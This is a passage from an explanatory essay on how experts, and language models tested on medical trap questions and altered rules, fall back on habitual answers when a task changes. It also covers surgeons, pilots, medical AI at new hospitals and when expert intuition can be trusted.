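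The contrast between good moves and blunders depends on only one position where the familiar move is good. Every player also saw that position before the three with blunders, so some may have learned to distrust the tempting corner. Some blunders do fool experts, as the losing move did in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment. Players who avoid a familiar blunder probably do so because they can see that the move is bad.

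The same mechanism may explain why radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan sometimes miss a second. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the first finding may draw attention to similar features and away from subtler ones, though they note that the cause is still in dispute.

### Medical questions that invite a habitual answer

AI researchers have used the Einstellung effect to test language models, mostly in medicine. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (mARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Each question contains a cue for a standard response and a detail that makes that response wrong.

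One of the questions describes a lethargic patient who takes two drugs that make bleeding more likely. Doctors would normally worry about bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain because of an invented condition called "Nobrain syndrome." The right answer is to ask for more of the patient's history. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose to reverse the effect of the blood thinner because of a possible brain bleed.

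Five physicians scored 66% on average. Among models available in December 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 48%. Several other models scored near or below 20%. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models that now includes mARC, reports that most of the questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

The physicians also got a third of the answers wrong, although mARC includes only questions that at least two of three physicians on a panel considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. We don't know why. Some may have given the habitual answer, while others may have been confused by an odd premise, such as a lethargic patient without a brain. The chess experiments could separate these explanations because the one-solution board showed whether players could find the better solution without the familiar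 one to distract them. mARC has no such versions of its questions, so a wrong answer from a physician or a model isn't necessarily due to the Einstellung effect.

Newer models have caught up with the physicians. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same 100 questions to models from 2025. The best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 75%. Five physicians, apparently the same five as before, again averaged 66%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the physicians' average ran from 55% to 75%. The questions had been public since the original study, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Still, a rise from 50% to 75% in about a year is good evidence that language models are not permanently stuck with habitual answers.

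Shidara and colleagues suggest that the models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people are. The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that at least three of the five had missed, and 73% on the rest. Over repeated runs, Claude was consistently right on 55% of the 20 and consistently wrong on 25%, with no clear result on the others. The five leading models were consistently right on 55% to 70% of the 20.

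This comparison is unfair to the physicians, because Shidara and colleagues chose the 20 questions because the physicians had scored poorly on them. Luck alone could produce a set like this. Suppose every physician had a 66% chance of answering each question correctly, so no question was harder than any other. On average, about 22 of the 100 questions would still be missed by at least three of the five physicians, who as a group would score about 35% on those questions. The actual figures were 20 questions and 36%.

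The questions surely vary in difficulty, but these scores aren't evidence that the 20 were especially likely to trap people. Five other physicians might do much better on them. If Shidara and colleagues had instead picked the 20 questions that Claude missed most often, the physicians would have looked more flexible than Claude. The scores on all 100 questions support the more modest conclusion that the best models of 2025 did about as well as a small group of physicians.

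### Paired cases and the trap rate

Models from the same year did much worse on a larger test. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of medical cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case, whose evidence fits one disease, and a trap case, which replaces the key evidence with evidence that points to another disease and keeps everything else the same.

For example, one control case describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain, breathlessness and a family history of collapsed lung. He has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lung. His symptoms and family history still suggest a collapsed lung.

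The trap rate counts how often a model sticks with the old diagnosis:

trap rate = pairs where the model diagnoses the control correctly and repeats that diagnosis on the trap / all pairs where it diagnoses the control correctly

Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and model-based systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a trap rate of 60.9%, the highest of the general-purpose models, and GPT-5's was 51.9%. The table includes both, along with two other general-purpose models and Lingshu-7B, a small medical model. The last three columns divide up the pairs in which the model got the control case right. The shares for correct and other diagnoses are calculated from the published scores.

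| Model | Control cases right | Trap case also right | Old diagnosis repeated (trap rate) | Some other wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more prone to the effect, a pattern they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". This would be the opposite of what happened with chess players. The trap rate does not by itself establish this, because a model can get a low trap rate by making other mistakes. Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate of all 17 models but got only 21% of the trap cases right. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis more often than Lingshu-7B and still got more trap cases right. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the claim better, because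 it had a higher trap rate than the other general models and also got fewer trap cases right.

The models often seem to have had the knowledge they needed. Chen and colleagues included a pair only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the trap case pointed to the new disease. When these three models had to make the diagnosis themselves, they repeated the old one in 46% to 61% of the pairs whose control case they had solved. Similarly, the chess experts could find the three-move win but missed it when the smothered mate was available. But confirming a diagnosis is easier than coming up with one, so a habitual answer may not explain the whole gap.

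The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the key evidence, like a chess player who doesn't look at the right part of the board. In the others, it mentioned the evidence but examined it too little or explained it away. GPT-5 sorted these errors itself, and people checked only a sample.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes a model list the patient's symptoms separately from its first guesses and check each possible disease against the evidence. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the system reduced the trap rate from 43% to 34% and raised the score on control cases from 40% to 69%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with such cases, because the system had learned from 853 cases prepared in the same way as the test.

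We can't say whether physicians would do better, because Chen and colleagues did not report giving them the test. Four physicians checked whether the cases and diagnoses made sense in 1,500 of the pairs, and approved 96%. They might have scored much lower on the test themselves, because Chen and colleagues deliberately selected cases in which the correct disease and its closest rival were almost equally probable. Even the best of the 17 models got barely half of the control cases right. A doctor who met the young man with chest pain would probably order a scan before choosing between a collapsed lung and a clot, but the test does not allow that.

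Both medical studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several stronger ones. The gain on mARC suggests that the newer models would also do better on the paired cases, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already strong reasoning models and still fell for more than half of the traps.

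## When the rules change: do experts lose more than novices?

The chess players who missed a shorter checkmate were still playing by the usual rules. A harsher test changes a rule so that a method the expert has used thousands of times no longer works. In some studies of this kind, experts' performance dropped more than novices' but stayed higher, while in others it fell below novices'. Falling below novices is much stronger evidence that expertise can do harm, since experts' performance can drop more simply because they started out better.

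### Bridge with new rules

Bridge is a card game for two pairs of partners. The pairs first bid in an auction on how many rounds they will win, then play their cards. Partners can't see each other's hands, so experienced players use their bids as a code to describe what they hold.

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg altered bridge and had experts and novices play it against a computer. Some of their changes were perceptual and others affected the game's deep structure. Renaming the suits, for instance, would be a surface change, because the best card to play would stay the same. Rewarding the lowest card in a round instead of the highest would be a deep change, because players would have to rethink which cards to keep. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes the new version as having a different bidding procedure.

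Bilalić and colleagues report that the experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to the deep changes, while perceptual changes impaired the novices more, possibly because experts think about what a card can do and novices rely more on how it looks.

The experts still beat the novices at the modified game, so they kept at least part of their advantage. *On Being an Expert* (Sternberg and Frensch, 1992) describes expertise as having both benefits and drawbacks, and here the benefits were still larger.

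The experts' extra loss doesn't prove that old habits got in their way, even leaving aside the choice of scale. Suppose a code of bids adds 20 points a session to an expert's score and 2 to that of a novice who barely knows it. If a new bidding procedure makes the code useless, the expert will lose 20 points and the novice 2, even if the expert never makes an old bid by mistake. Experts who kept making the old bids, or who did worse than novices, would be better evidence of interference.

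### Accountants and a new tax law

In a study by Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991), expert accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, which are expenses a business subtracts from its income before working out its tax. According to Wiley, the experts were less likely than the novices to apply this new information correctly.

The experts most likely did worse because they had a ready answer from years of allowing these deductions, while the novices had to rely mostly on what they had just read. The experts' higher starting point cannot explain the result, because they fell behind the novices, and neither can the difficulty of the law, because the novices coped with it better.

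The accountants were tested on a law they had only just learned about, but most of their work involves rules that have not changed, so the result doesn't show that a business should hire novices to do its taxes. Hinds and Pfeffer suggested in 2003 that organisations could try using people with intermediate knowledge in place of experts. The bridge result is a reason to be careful with this suggestion, because the experts were still the better players after the change that hurt them most.

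Novices can also outperform experts for reasons unrelated to habit. Wiley cites studies in which doctors diagnosed cases more accurately than less experienced colleagues but remembered less of the exact information they had read. Expert programmers were worse than novices at recognising programs they had analysed, and expert radiologists were worse at recognising normal X-rays they had already seen. In these studies, the experts seem to have kept the meaning and dropped the details. That is usually sensible, since a doctor needs to diagnose a case correctly, not remember its wording. The accountants' mistake is more serious because applying tax law is their job.

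### How a habit could override a new rule

The usual explanation for experts' trouble with new rules is automatization, in which practice makes a skill fast and nearly effortless. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin wrote in 1984 that an automatic process is neither limited by memory capacity nor under a person's direct control. Automatization normally helps by freeing attention for other parts of the task. It becomes a problem when a task looks familiar enough to trigger the usual response but requires a different one.

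The psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a more detailed account in 1988. In his theory, a beginner works out each answer by a slow general method, and memory stores the case and its solution. When the same problem comes up again, recall and the general method run at the same time, and the person uses whichever answer comes first. Each case adds another stored solution, so with practice recall finishes first more and more often.

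If a rule then changes, the person must apply the new rule by the slow method, because no stored solution reflects it yet. The old solutions remain in memory, and an expert has far more of them than a novice, so an old answer is more likely to come to mind before the expert has worked out the new one. On this account, extra time would help only if the expert used it to check the first answer.

John Anderson's theory of skill, ACT-R, suggests another way this can happen. A learner starts with facts and general information about a task. Practice turns these into rules for action, combines simple rules into complex ones and strengthens the rules that produce good results. A new accountant might check that the law allows an expense before deducting it. After years of practice, the accountant may see the expense and deduct it without checking. If so, learning that the law has changed won't necessarily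 change what the accountant does.

Research on expertise also gives a reason to expect experts to lose less than novices. As experts learn, they store more finely differentiated patterns and connect them to a wider range of actions, so they should notice small differences that call for a different response. Bilalić and colleagues infer that people should become less likely to get stuck in a stereotyped response as they gain expertise. This fits their finding that stronger chess players were more likely to find a better solution than the familiar smothered mate.

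Both accounts could be right about different kinds of change. In the chess experiments, the important difference was visible on the board, so a skilled player could see it. But a bridge hand looks the same under the old and new bidding rules, and a receipt looks the same before and after a change in tax law. People have to remember that the rule has changed, and skill at reading the cards or the receipt doesn't help them do that.

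### Entrenchment and the newcomer's advantage

Experts may also differ in how firmly they hold to old rules. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane defines cognitive entrenchment as high stability in a person's domain schemas. A schema is an organised body of knowledge about how something normally works, such as what a standard tax return contains. Dane proposes that entrenchment depends on people's work environment and where they focus their attention, as well as on how much expertise they have. He therefore thinks experts can avoid the inflexibility associated with expertise.

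This proposal is theoretical, but it has a plausible consequence for experiments on changed rules. An accountant who deals with new tax laws every year might handle another change better than an equally skilled accountant whose rules have stayed the same for decades. If so, a single figure for how much "experts" lose would hide a large difference between them. Even if both had prepared the same number of returns, their training distributions would differ in how often the rules had changed.

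The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that the people who invent a new scientific paradigm have almost always been very young or very new to the field. He thought they were less committed to the traditional rules and so more likely to see that those rules no longer worked.

Kuhn's observation is weak evidence that newcomers cope better with change. It starts from people who succeeded and leaves out the many young scientists who did not, so it gives no success rate to compare with that of older scientists. Inventing a new paradigm also requires realising that the old rules are inadequate. The bridge players and accountants had an easier task because the experimenters gave them the new rules.

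### Tilted glasses and baseball puzzles

People often cite two other studies as evidence that expertise makes people inflexible, though neither cleanly tests what happens when a rule changes. One used the water-level task, which the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder made famous. People see a tilted container and judge the angle of the water inside. The surface stays horizontal however far the container tilts.

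Hecht and Proffitt (1995) suggested that waitresses and bartenders did poorly on this task because they think about liquid in a way that helps them carry drinks without spilling, and then fail to switch to the way of thinking the task requires. This resembles the explanation for the accountants, but the effect may not be real, since the better-controlled repeat by Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997) found the opposite.

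Wiley ran three experiments on baseball knowledge using an adapted Remote Associates Test. In a typical item, participants see three words and try to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For example, "plate", "broken" and "shot" all go with "glass". A baseball fan may think first of "home", because of home plate, and "broken home" seems to confirm it. But "home" does not go with "shot".

Wiley argues that people who knew more about baseball scored worse because their knowledge kept them searching in an area that did not contain the solution. This is the Einstellung effect again, produced by years of following a sport rather than a few minutes of practice on water-jug problems.

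These experiments are good evidence that knowledge can lead people towards a wrong answer. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because Wiley designed the misleading items to cause it. They also don't measure a loss of baseball skill, since nobody played baseball or answered questions about it.

### Is a changed game a new game?

Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies test people outside their own domain, and this objection extends to bridge. In their view, changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which bridge experts are not experts.

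The objection is strongest against the baseball study. Solving word puzzles is a different activity from following baseball, and Wiley's misleading items made baseball knowledge a hindrance. The objection also applies to the water-level study, though the failed replication is a more serious problem.

The argument that changing the rules creates a new game is less convincing for bridge. The experts beat the novices at the modified game, which means that much of their knowledge must still have applied. The modified game was new in one respect and familiar in most others, and a test of brittleness should measure how much skill carries over in such a case. If every rule change counted as creating a new game, no rule change could show that an expert was brittle.

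The objection hardly applies to the accountants. Accountants remain experts when tax laws change, because learning and applying new rules is part of their profession. Of the four studies, the accounting study is therefore the best evidence that experts can do worse than novices within their own field, though one study of one profession is weak support for a general conclusion.

### Giving a language model altered rules

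The same design works for language models. An experimenter takes a task that is common in the training text, states a different rule and compares the scores. Arithmetic in base 9 is a convenient example. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" stands for nine. To add 27 and 62, start on the right: 7 plus 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 plus 6 plus 1 is also nine, so write 0 and carry 1 again:

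27 + 62 = 100 in base 9

27 + 62 = 89 in base 10

An answer of 89, which contains a digit that does not exist in base 9, is a recognisable sign of falling back on the usual rule. An answer of 90 would more likely be a slip in carrying. Counting the two kinds of error separately matters for the same reason as in bridge. A model may have seen the answers to many ordinary sums in training, and those answers are useless in base 9. Its score could fall because it has lost this help, even if it never confuses the two systems.

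The choice of sums matters too. In base 9, 21 plus 34 is 55, as it is in base 10, because neither column reaches nine. A model that still added in base 10 would get this sum right, so a test full of such sums would overstate its flexibility.

Chess offers a similar test. If the knights and bishops swap starting squares, a bishop stands where White's king-side knight normally does, so the knight's usual jump to the third row, one of the most common opening moves, is illegal. A model that plays this move has used the old setup, which is a different kind of mistake from choosing a legal but poor move.

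If a model scores low, the experimenter also needs to check that it understood the instruction, and could do so by asking which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). A model that counts correctly but still gives 89 for the sum has understood the new rule but failed to apply it, as the accountants apparently did. A model that can't count in base 9 has a more basic problem.

This differs from the tests on shuffled chess positions, where the pieces moved by the usual rules, and from the medical trap cases, where the patient's history changed but the medical knowledge needed for the diagnosis did not.

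An experimenter comparing people with models would have to give both the same sums and the same explanation of base 9. People should have paper and enough time, since otherwise the test would also measure their memory. Most adults have practised base 10 since childhood, so they would probably write the base 10 answer, such as 89, now and then. Someone who excuses a bridge expert because modified bridge is a new game should also excuse a model that has learned base 10 and makes mistakes in base 9.

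## Experts in a neighbouring speciality or an unfamiliar setting

The bridge players and accountants had to cope with a new rule. Working experts probably face a smaller change more often. The rules stay the same, so nobody could object that the experts are playing a new game, but the case belongs to a neighbouring speciality or the work takes place somewhere else. For example, a heart specialist may cover a general ward for a weekend, or a surgeon may operate at a second hospital.

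### Chess players outside their own opening

Strong chess players tend to repeat the same few openings, while beginners try more of them. Two players with the same rating can therefore know quite different positions well.

In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić and colleagues gave specialists in two chess openings, ranging from Candidate Masters to grandmasters, positions to remember and problems to solve. The positions came from both openings, along with some neutral ones that were hard to assign to any opening. Each opening was familiar to one group and less familiar to the other. If one opening had produced easier positions, both groups would have done better on it.

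According to *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014), all but one of the chess players did best on positions from their own opening. On those positions, they performed about as well as players whose general skill was one standard deviation, or 200 rating points, higher. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* states that a grandmaster plays only at the level of a master outside their speciality.

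A player who is effectively 200 points weaker should score about 24% instead of 50% against an equally rated opponent who knows the opening, if the loss on test positions lasts for a whole game. The loss may shrink once the game moves beyond the positions the opponent has studied.

The drop is much smaller in relative terms. A grandmaster rated 2500 who plays like a 2300 loses 200 points of a 1,000-point advantage over an average rated player, or 20%. The percentage would be smaller still if measured against an untrained person, who would be weaker than the average rated player. The 200-point loss is also about a third of the loss in the smothered-mate experiment, where the experimenters had picked the position to mislead.

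The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues tested lost nearly 240 points in Chess960, slightly more than these specialists lost outside their openings. But shuffling the back row is a bigger change than switching openings, so the network doesn't look especially brittle compared with them. The comparison is loose because the network played full games and the specialists solved set problems.

The specialists also looked further ahead and considered fewer alternatives in their own opening than outside it. A likely reason is that they already knew which moves were worth considering there, so they could spend their time following those up.

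This is some of the evidence missing from Lenat's argument that people fall back on more general knowledge when their expertise runs out. Gobet and colleagues cite similar studies in medicine, political science and the design of experiments, in which experts outside their speciality turned to general methods and lost some of their advantage. The chess players fit Lenat's account of a graceful decline fairly well, since a grandmaster who drops to master level is still far better than most players.

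Bilalić and colleagues are less optimistic. They think that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with that type of problem than on general strategies, and that teachers are unlikely to find a general strategy that works everywhere. Both conclusions can be true, because the grandmaster falls back on a large stock of other chess knowledge, which would not help with a faulty circuit.

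### Physicians who diagnose their own speciality

*Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality* (2002) notes that medical subspecialists can give better care than primary care physicians for some conditions within their field, but that many also treat patients outside it.

In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), Hashem, Chi and Friedman gave four patient cases each to 32 board-certified physicians from four branches of internal medicine, and analysed what the physicians said as they worked through the cases. The physicians thought of more possible diagnoses within their own speciality than outside it, and considered those diagnoses more probable. Hashem and colleagues describe this as "pulling" cases towards the speciality.

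A heart specialist's habit of favouring heart disease may be reasonable in the clinic where they learned it. Suppose that 80% of the clinic's breathless patients have heart disease and 20% have lung disease, so the odds of heart disease are 4 to 1. A test result that is twice as common in lung disease halves those odds to 2 to 1, so heart disease is still more likely, at 67%. On a general ward where the two diseases are equally common, the same result makes the odds 1 to 2, and the probability of heart disease falls to 33%. A specialist who brings the clinic's odds to the ward will favour the less likely diagnosis, even after reading the test correctly.

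These figures are invented, and Hashem and colleagues' results don't establish that the physicians reasoned this way. The physicians might instead think of heart diseases first because they know more of them. Either way, the study is better evidence about the direction of specialists' errors than about how many they make, because a physician can overrate a favourite diagnosis and still choose the right one.

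MYCIN made an extreme version of the same error when it diagnosed meningitis in a broken bicycle. Both the physicians and the program erred towards what they had learned most about, but a heart specialist knows that other organs exist and can be talked out of a heart diagnosis.

### Surgeons at a second hospital

Some surgeons perform the same operation at two hospitals. Huckman and Pisano (2003) used this to study how much of a surgeon's skill carries over from one hospital to the other. Their working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, was later published as a journal article, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006).

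The study covered more than 38,000 heart bypass operations, in which a surgeon uses a piece of vein or artery from elsewhere in the patient's body to route blood around a blockage. The operations were performed in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995 by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average three-month period, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. Since these surgeons worked at different hospitals at about the same time, a difference in their results between hospitals can't come from years of added experience.

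Huckman and Pisano estimated how a patient's risk of dying in hospital varied with the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous three months, at that hospital and elsewhere. They allowed for the patient's age and other illnesses, and in some versions for the earlier death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. Their main estimates imply the following changes in the odds of death:

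ten more operations at the same hospital: e^(−0.0111 × 10) ≈ 0.895, or 10.5% lower odds

ten more operations at other hospitals: e^(−0.0007 × 10) ≈ 0.993, or 0.7% lower odds

Recent practice at a hospital was therefore associated with better results there, while practice elsewhere made almost no difference. The estimate for practice elsewhere has a margin of error from about 10% lower odds to 9% higher, so such practice may well help a little. The evidence for a gap between the two estimates is stronger, since a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

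Individual surgeons' figures can look much more striking. One surgeon lost 0.7% of 143 patients at one hospital and 6.8% of 74 at another, and the difference was still fivefold after adjusting for how ill the patients were. But those rates represent one death and five deaths, and Huckman and Pisano chose this surgeon as an example because the contrast was so stark. Overall, surgeons who divided their time between hospitals had an adjusted death rate of 3.35%, against 3.01% for the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

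The surgeons themselves may not have performed worse at the hospital where they operated less often. A bypass operation also needs an anaesthetist, nurses and technicians, who usually work for a single hospital. Teams that know each other well can often operate with very little talk, but a surgeon who goes to a second hospital leaves the usual team behind. The death rate reflects how well everyone in the room works together.

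A surgeon who does many bypass operations at a hospital may also get better help there, such as the best anaesthetist, because bypass surgery brings in a lot of money. To test this, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the calculation. The benefit of practice at the same hospital became smaller but did not disappear, which suggests that familiarity matters as well as influence. However, the gap between practice at the same hospital and practice elsewhere could then arise by chance 13% of the time. They call this part of their evidence suggestive but not definitive.

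Splitting operations between hospitals probably raises the death rate of a surgeon's patients only modestly. Huckman and Pisano imagined a surgeon with a typical death rate of 3.00% who does 60% of operations at one hospital and 40% at another. Moving all the operations to the main hospital would lower the rate by 0.32 percentage points. They estimated that if every Pennsylvania surgeon who split their time did this, about 12 fewer patients would die each year, out of 598. The estimate assumes that more practice improves survival, and that the surgeons and hospitals are otherwise equally good.

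### Pilots and the unexpected emergency

Airline pilots offer a cleaner test because the situation can change while the cockpit stays the same. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, run by Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in ways they had not met before.

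The perfect scores in the familiar version show that the pilots had learned what to do, as the one-solution board did for the chess players. The simulator did not change, so it is hard to blame the equipment, though we could for a surgeon in a strange operating room. Of the human studies in this section, this one comes closest to the definition of brittleness used here.

Geven's explanation is that pilots in a typical drill know which emergency is coming and when, and practise only the response. In the air, they have to recognise the emergency first, and it can look different each time. The drills cover the right emergencies but present them in too few ways, so the pilots' training distribution is narrower than a list of the emergencies would suggest.

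Surprise may itself impair pilots' performance. Williams noticed that some pilots became flustered, and said that it is hard to stay calm and focused in an emergency. An experimenter could separate the effect of surprise from that of an unfamiliar presentation by warning some pilots that something was about to go wrong without telling them what. If the warned pilots did well, surprise would be the main problem, whereas if they still failed to identify the emergency, the main problem would be recognition.

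"Frequently" doesn't give a rate, so we can't tell whether the pilots lost a little or most of their advantage over an untrained person. An untrained person in a 747 would presumably do very badly in both versions, so even a pilot who made a critical error might have kept a large part of that advantage.

### Medical AI at a new hospital

External validation is the medical software equivalent of a surgeon's second hospital. Developers build a program from one hospital's records or scans and first test it on other patients from that hospital. In external validation, researchers then run it unchanged on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

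A common score for such programs is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a program's AUC fell from 0.90 at its home hospital to 0.80 at a new one, it would lose 0.10 of its 0.40 advantage over guessing, a relative drop of 25%.

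A program can also become much less useful at a new hospital without getting any worse at telling patients apart. Suppose it raises an alarm for 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it:

| | Home hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

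Because the disease is rarer at the new hospital, a larger share of the alarms would be false, and the nurses would soon learn to ignore them. The program has the same ability as before, and its AUC need not change. The heart specialist has the same problem on the general ward. The hospital can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring a higher risk score before the alarm sounds.

A program that has learned the wrong clue is harder to correct than a radiologist who relies on the same clue. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds. If the machine's images have a distinctive look, a program could learn to treat that look as a sign of serious illness. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the clue would be useless and the program's AUC would fall. A radiologist might use the clue too, but would also know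 what a portable machine is and could stop relying on the clue after talking to the staff.

As with the surgeons, the setting may cause some of the loss in accuracy. A new hospital may have older scanners whose images are harder for anyone to read. To allow for this, researchers should give the same images from both hospitals to radiologists who work at neither. If the radiologists' accuracy fell as much as the program's at the new hospital, the program would be no more brittle than they are.

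It is easier to trace the cause of a drop in performance in software than in human experts. Researchers can run identical copies of a program at two hospitals on the same day, or test one copy on scans of the same patients from two machines. Huckman and Pisano had to rely on statistical adjustments because nobody can copy a surgeon or repeat the same operation on the same patient.

### Putting the losses on one scale

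Only the chess study directly reports the loss as an equivalent difference in skill, but the surgeons' figures allow a rough conversion. Huckman and Pisano ranked surgeons by death rate, where a lower percentile is better, and calculated that a surgeon at the 50th percentile would move to the 43rd by no longer splitting operations 60/40 between two hospitals. On a bell curve, this is about 0.2 standard deviations.

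| Experts | What changed | Loss | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players | Positions from outside their own opening | 200 rating points | About 1 |
| Physicians | Cases from outside their speciality | A bias towards their own field | Unknown |
| Surgeons | A 60/40 split instead of one hospital | 0.32 points of mortality | About 0.2 |
| Pilots | A practised emergency in an unfamiliar form | From all correct to frequent errors | Unknown |

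Differences measured in standard deviations aren't comparable between chess players and surgeons, so we can't conclude that chess players are five times as brittle. The standard deviation in chess covers everyone with a rating, including weak club players, while heart surgeons have all had years of specialist training. Luck also affects how many of a surgeon's patients die, which increases the variation between surgeons and makes a real difference look smaller in standard deviations. The surgeons in the calculation also already knew both hospitals, and they might do much worse in their first week at a new one.

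Researchers also can't place an AUC on this scale without more data. They would need many doctors' scores on the same patients to tell which doctors the program matched at its home hospital and which it matched at the new one. The losses in this section therefore support only the loose conclusion that experts can lose a noticeable part of their skill after quite a small change of speciality or setting, and that how much they lose depends heavily on the field and the change.

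### One model, many specialities

A language model complicates the comparison because it has no single speciality to leave. Chen and colleagues' paired cases covered 49 diseases, and the same model tried to diagnose all of them. Many language models can also write computer programs and answer questions about tax law, a wider range than any human expert covers.

Suppose a heart specialist diagnoses 90% of heart cases correctly and 60% of skin cases, while a language model diagnoses 80% of both correctly. The specialist loses 30 percentage points by changing fields and the model loses none, so by this measure the model is less brittle. But a hospital would send the skin cases to a skin specialist, who might also get 90% right. The model would then be less accurate than the hospital's specialists in both fields.

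The fairer comparison depends on who would otherwise see the patient. In a remote clinic with one doctor, it makes sense to compare the model with that doctor across every kind of case. In a large hospital, the model should be compared with the right specialist for each case, and its breadth matters much less.

Competence in many subjects also doesn't guarantee consistent performance within one. GPT-5 could diagnose many kinds of disease, but its trap rate on the paired cases was 52%. A heart specialist who struggles on a skin ward might do better than that on a changed heart case, and comparing average scores across specialities would not show this difference.

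## Which environments produce expert intuition that can be trusted

Experts can lose skill when a task changes only if they already had it, and in some professions people gain very little skill even from long experience. A stock picker who does badly in a new kind of market may have been no better in the old one, in which case the failure isn't brittleness.

### Firefighters and clinicians

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when to trust a professional's intuition, meaning a judgement that comes to mind on its own, and reported their conclusions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied experts at work and admired them, while Kahneman had run experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

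Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, grew out of the chess research of de Groot, Chase and Simon. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who have too little time to weigh a list of options. Most commanders thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had guessed. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and turned to another option only if they couldn't make it work.

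Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of these signs were the opposite of those in adults, so experience with adult patients could have misled a nurse.

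Kahneman's heuristics and biases tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, and were still more accurate in almost every case. A 2000 review of 136 such studies was less one-sided, with the formulas doing better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and no difference in the other 65.

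Lewis Goldberg's 1970 experiment suggests one reason why clinicians are less accurate than formulas. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than their clinicians. Each formula used only the clinician's own way of weighing the test scores, but applied it identically every time, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days.

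Researchers in the two traditions also held experts to different standards. Those in Klein's compared professionals with their best colleagues, and those in Kahneman's compared them with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can easily meet only one of these standards, by predicting better than a novice but worse than a formula.

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored information to mind. They conclude that an intuition is skilled only if the environment is valid, meaning that the available cues are stably related to outcomes, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

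A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander's environment is fairly valid. Public information about a company is unlikely to predict how its share price will move, because the price would already reflect any information that did. A valid environment can still be uncertain. In poker, good play reliably improves the odds, but a good player still loses many hands.

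Even in a valid environment, people need a chance to learn its patterns before their intuition can be trusted. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding on the structural supports has unexpected damage. There may be warning signs, but hardly any firefighter has seen enough fires like this to recognize them. The fire is out of distribution for the crew, yet their years of practice on house fires may give them an intuition that feels as convincing as usual.

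### Professions with and without reliable experts

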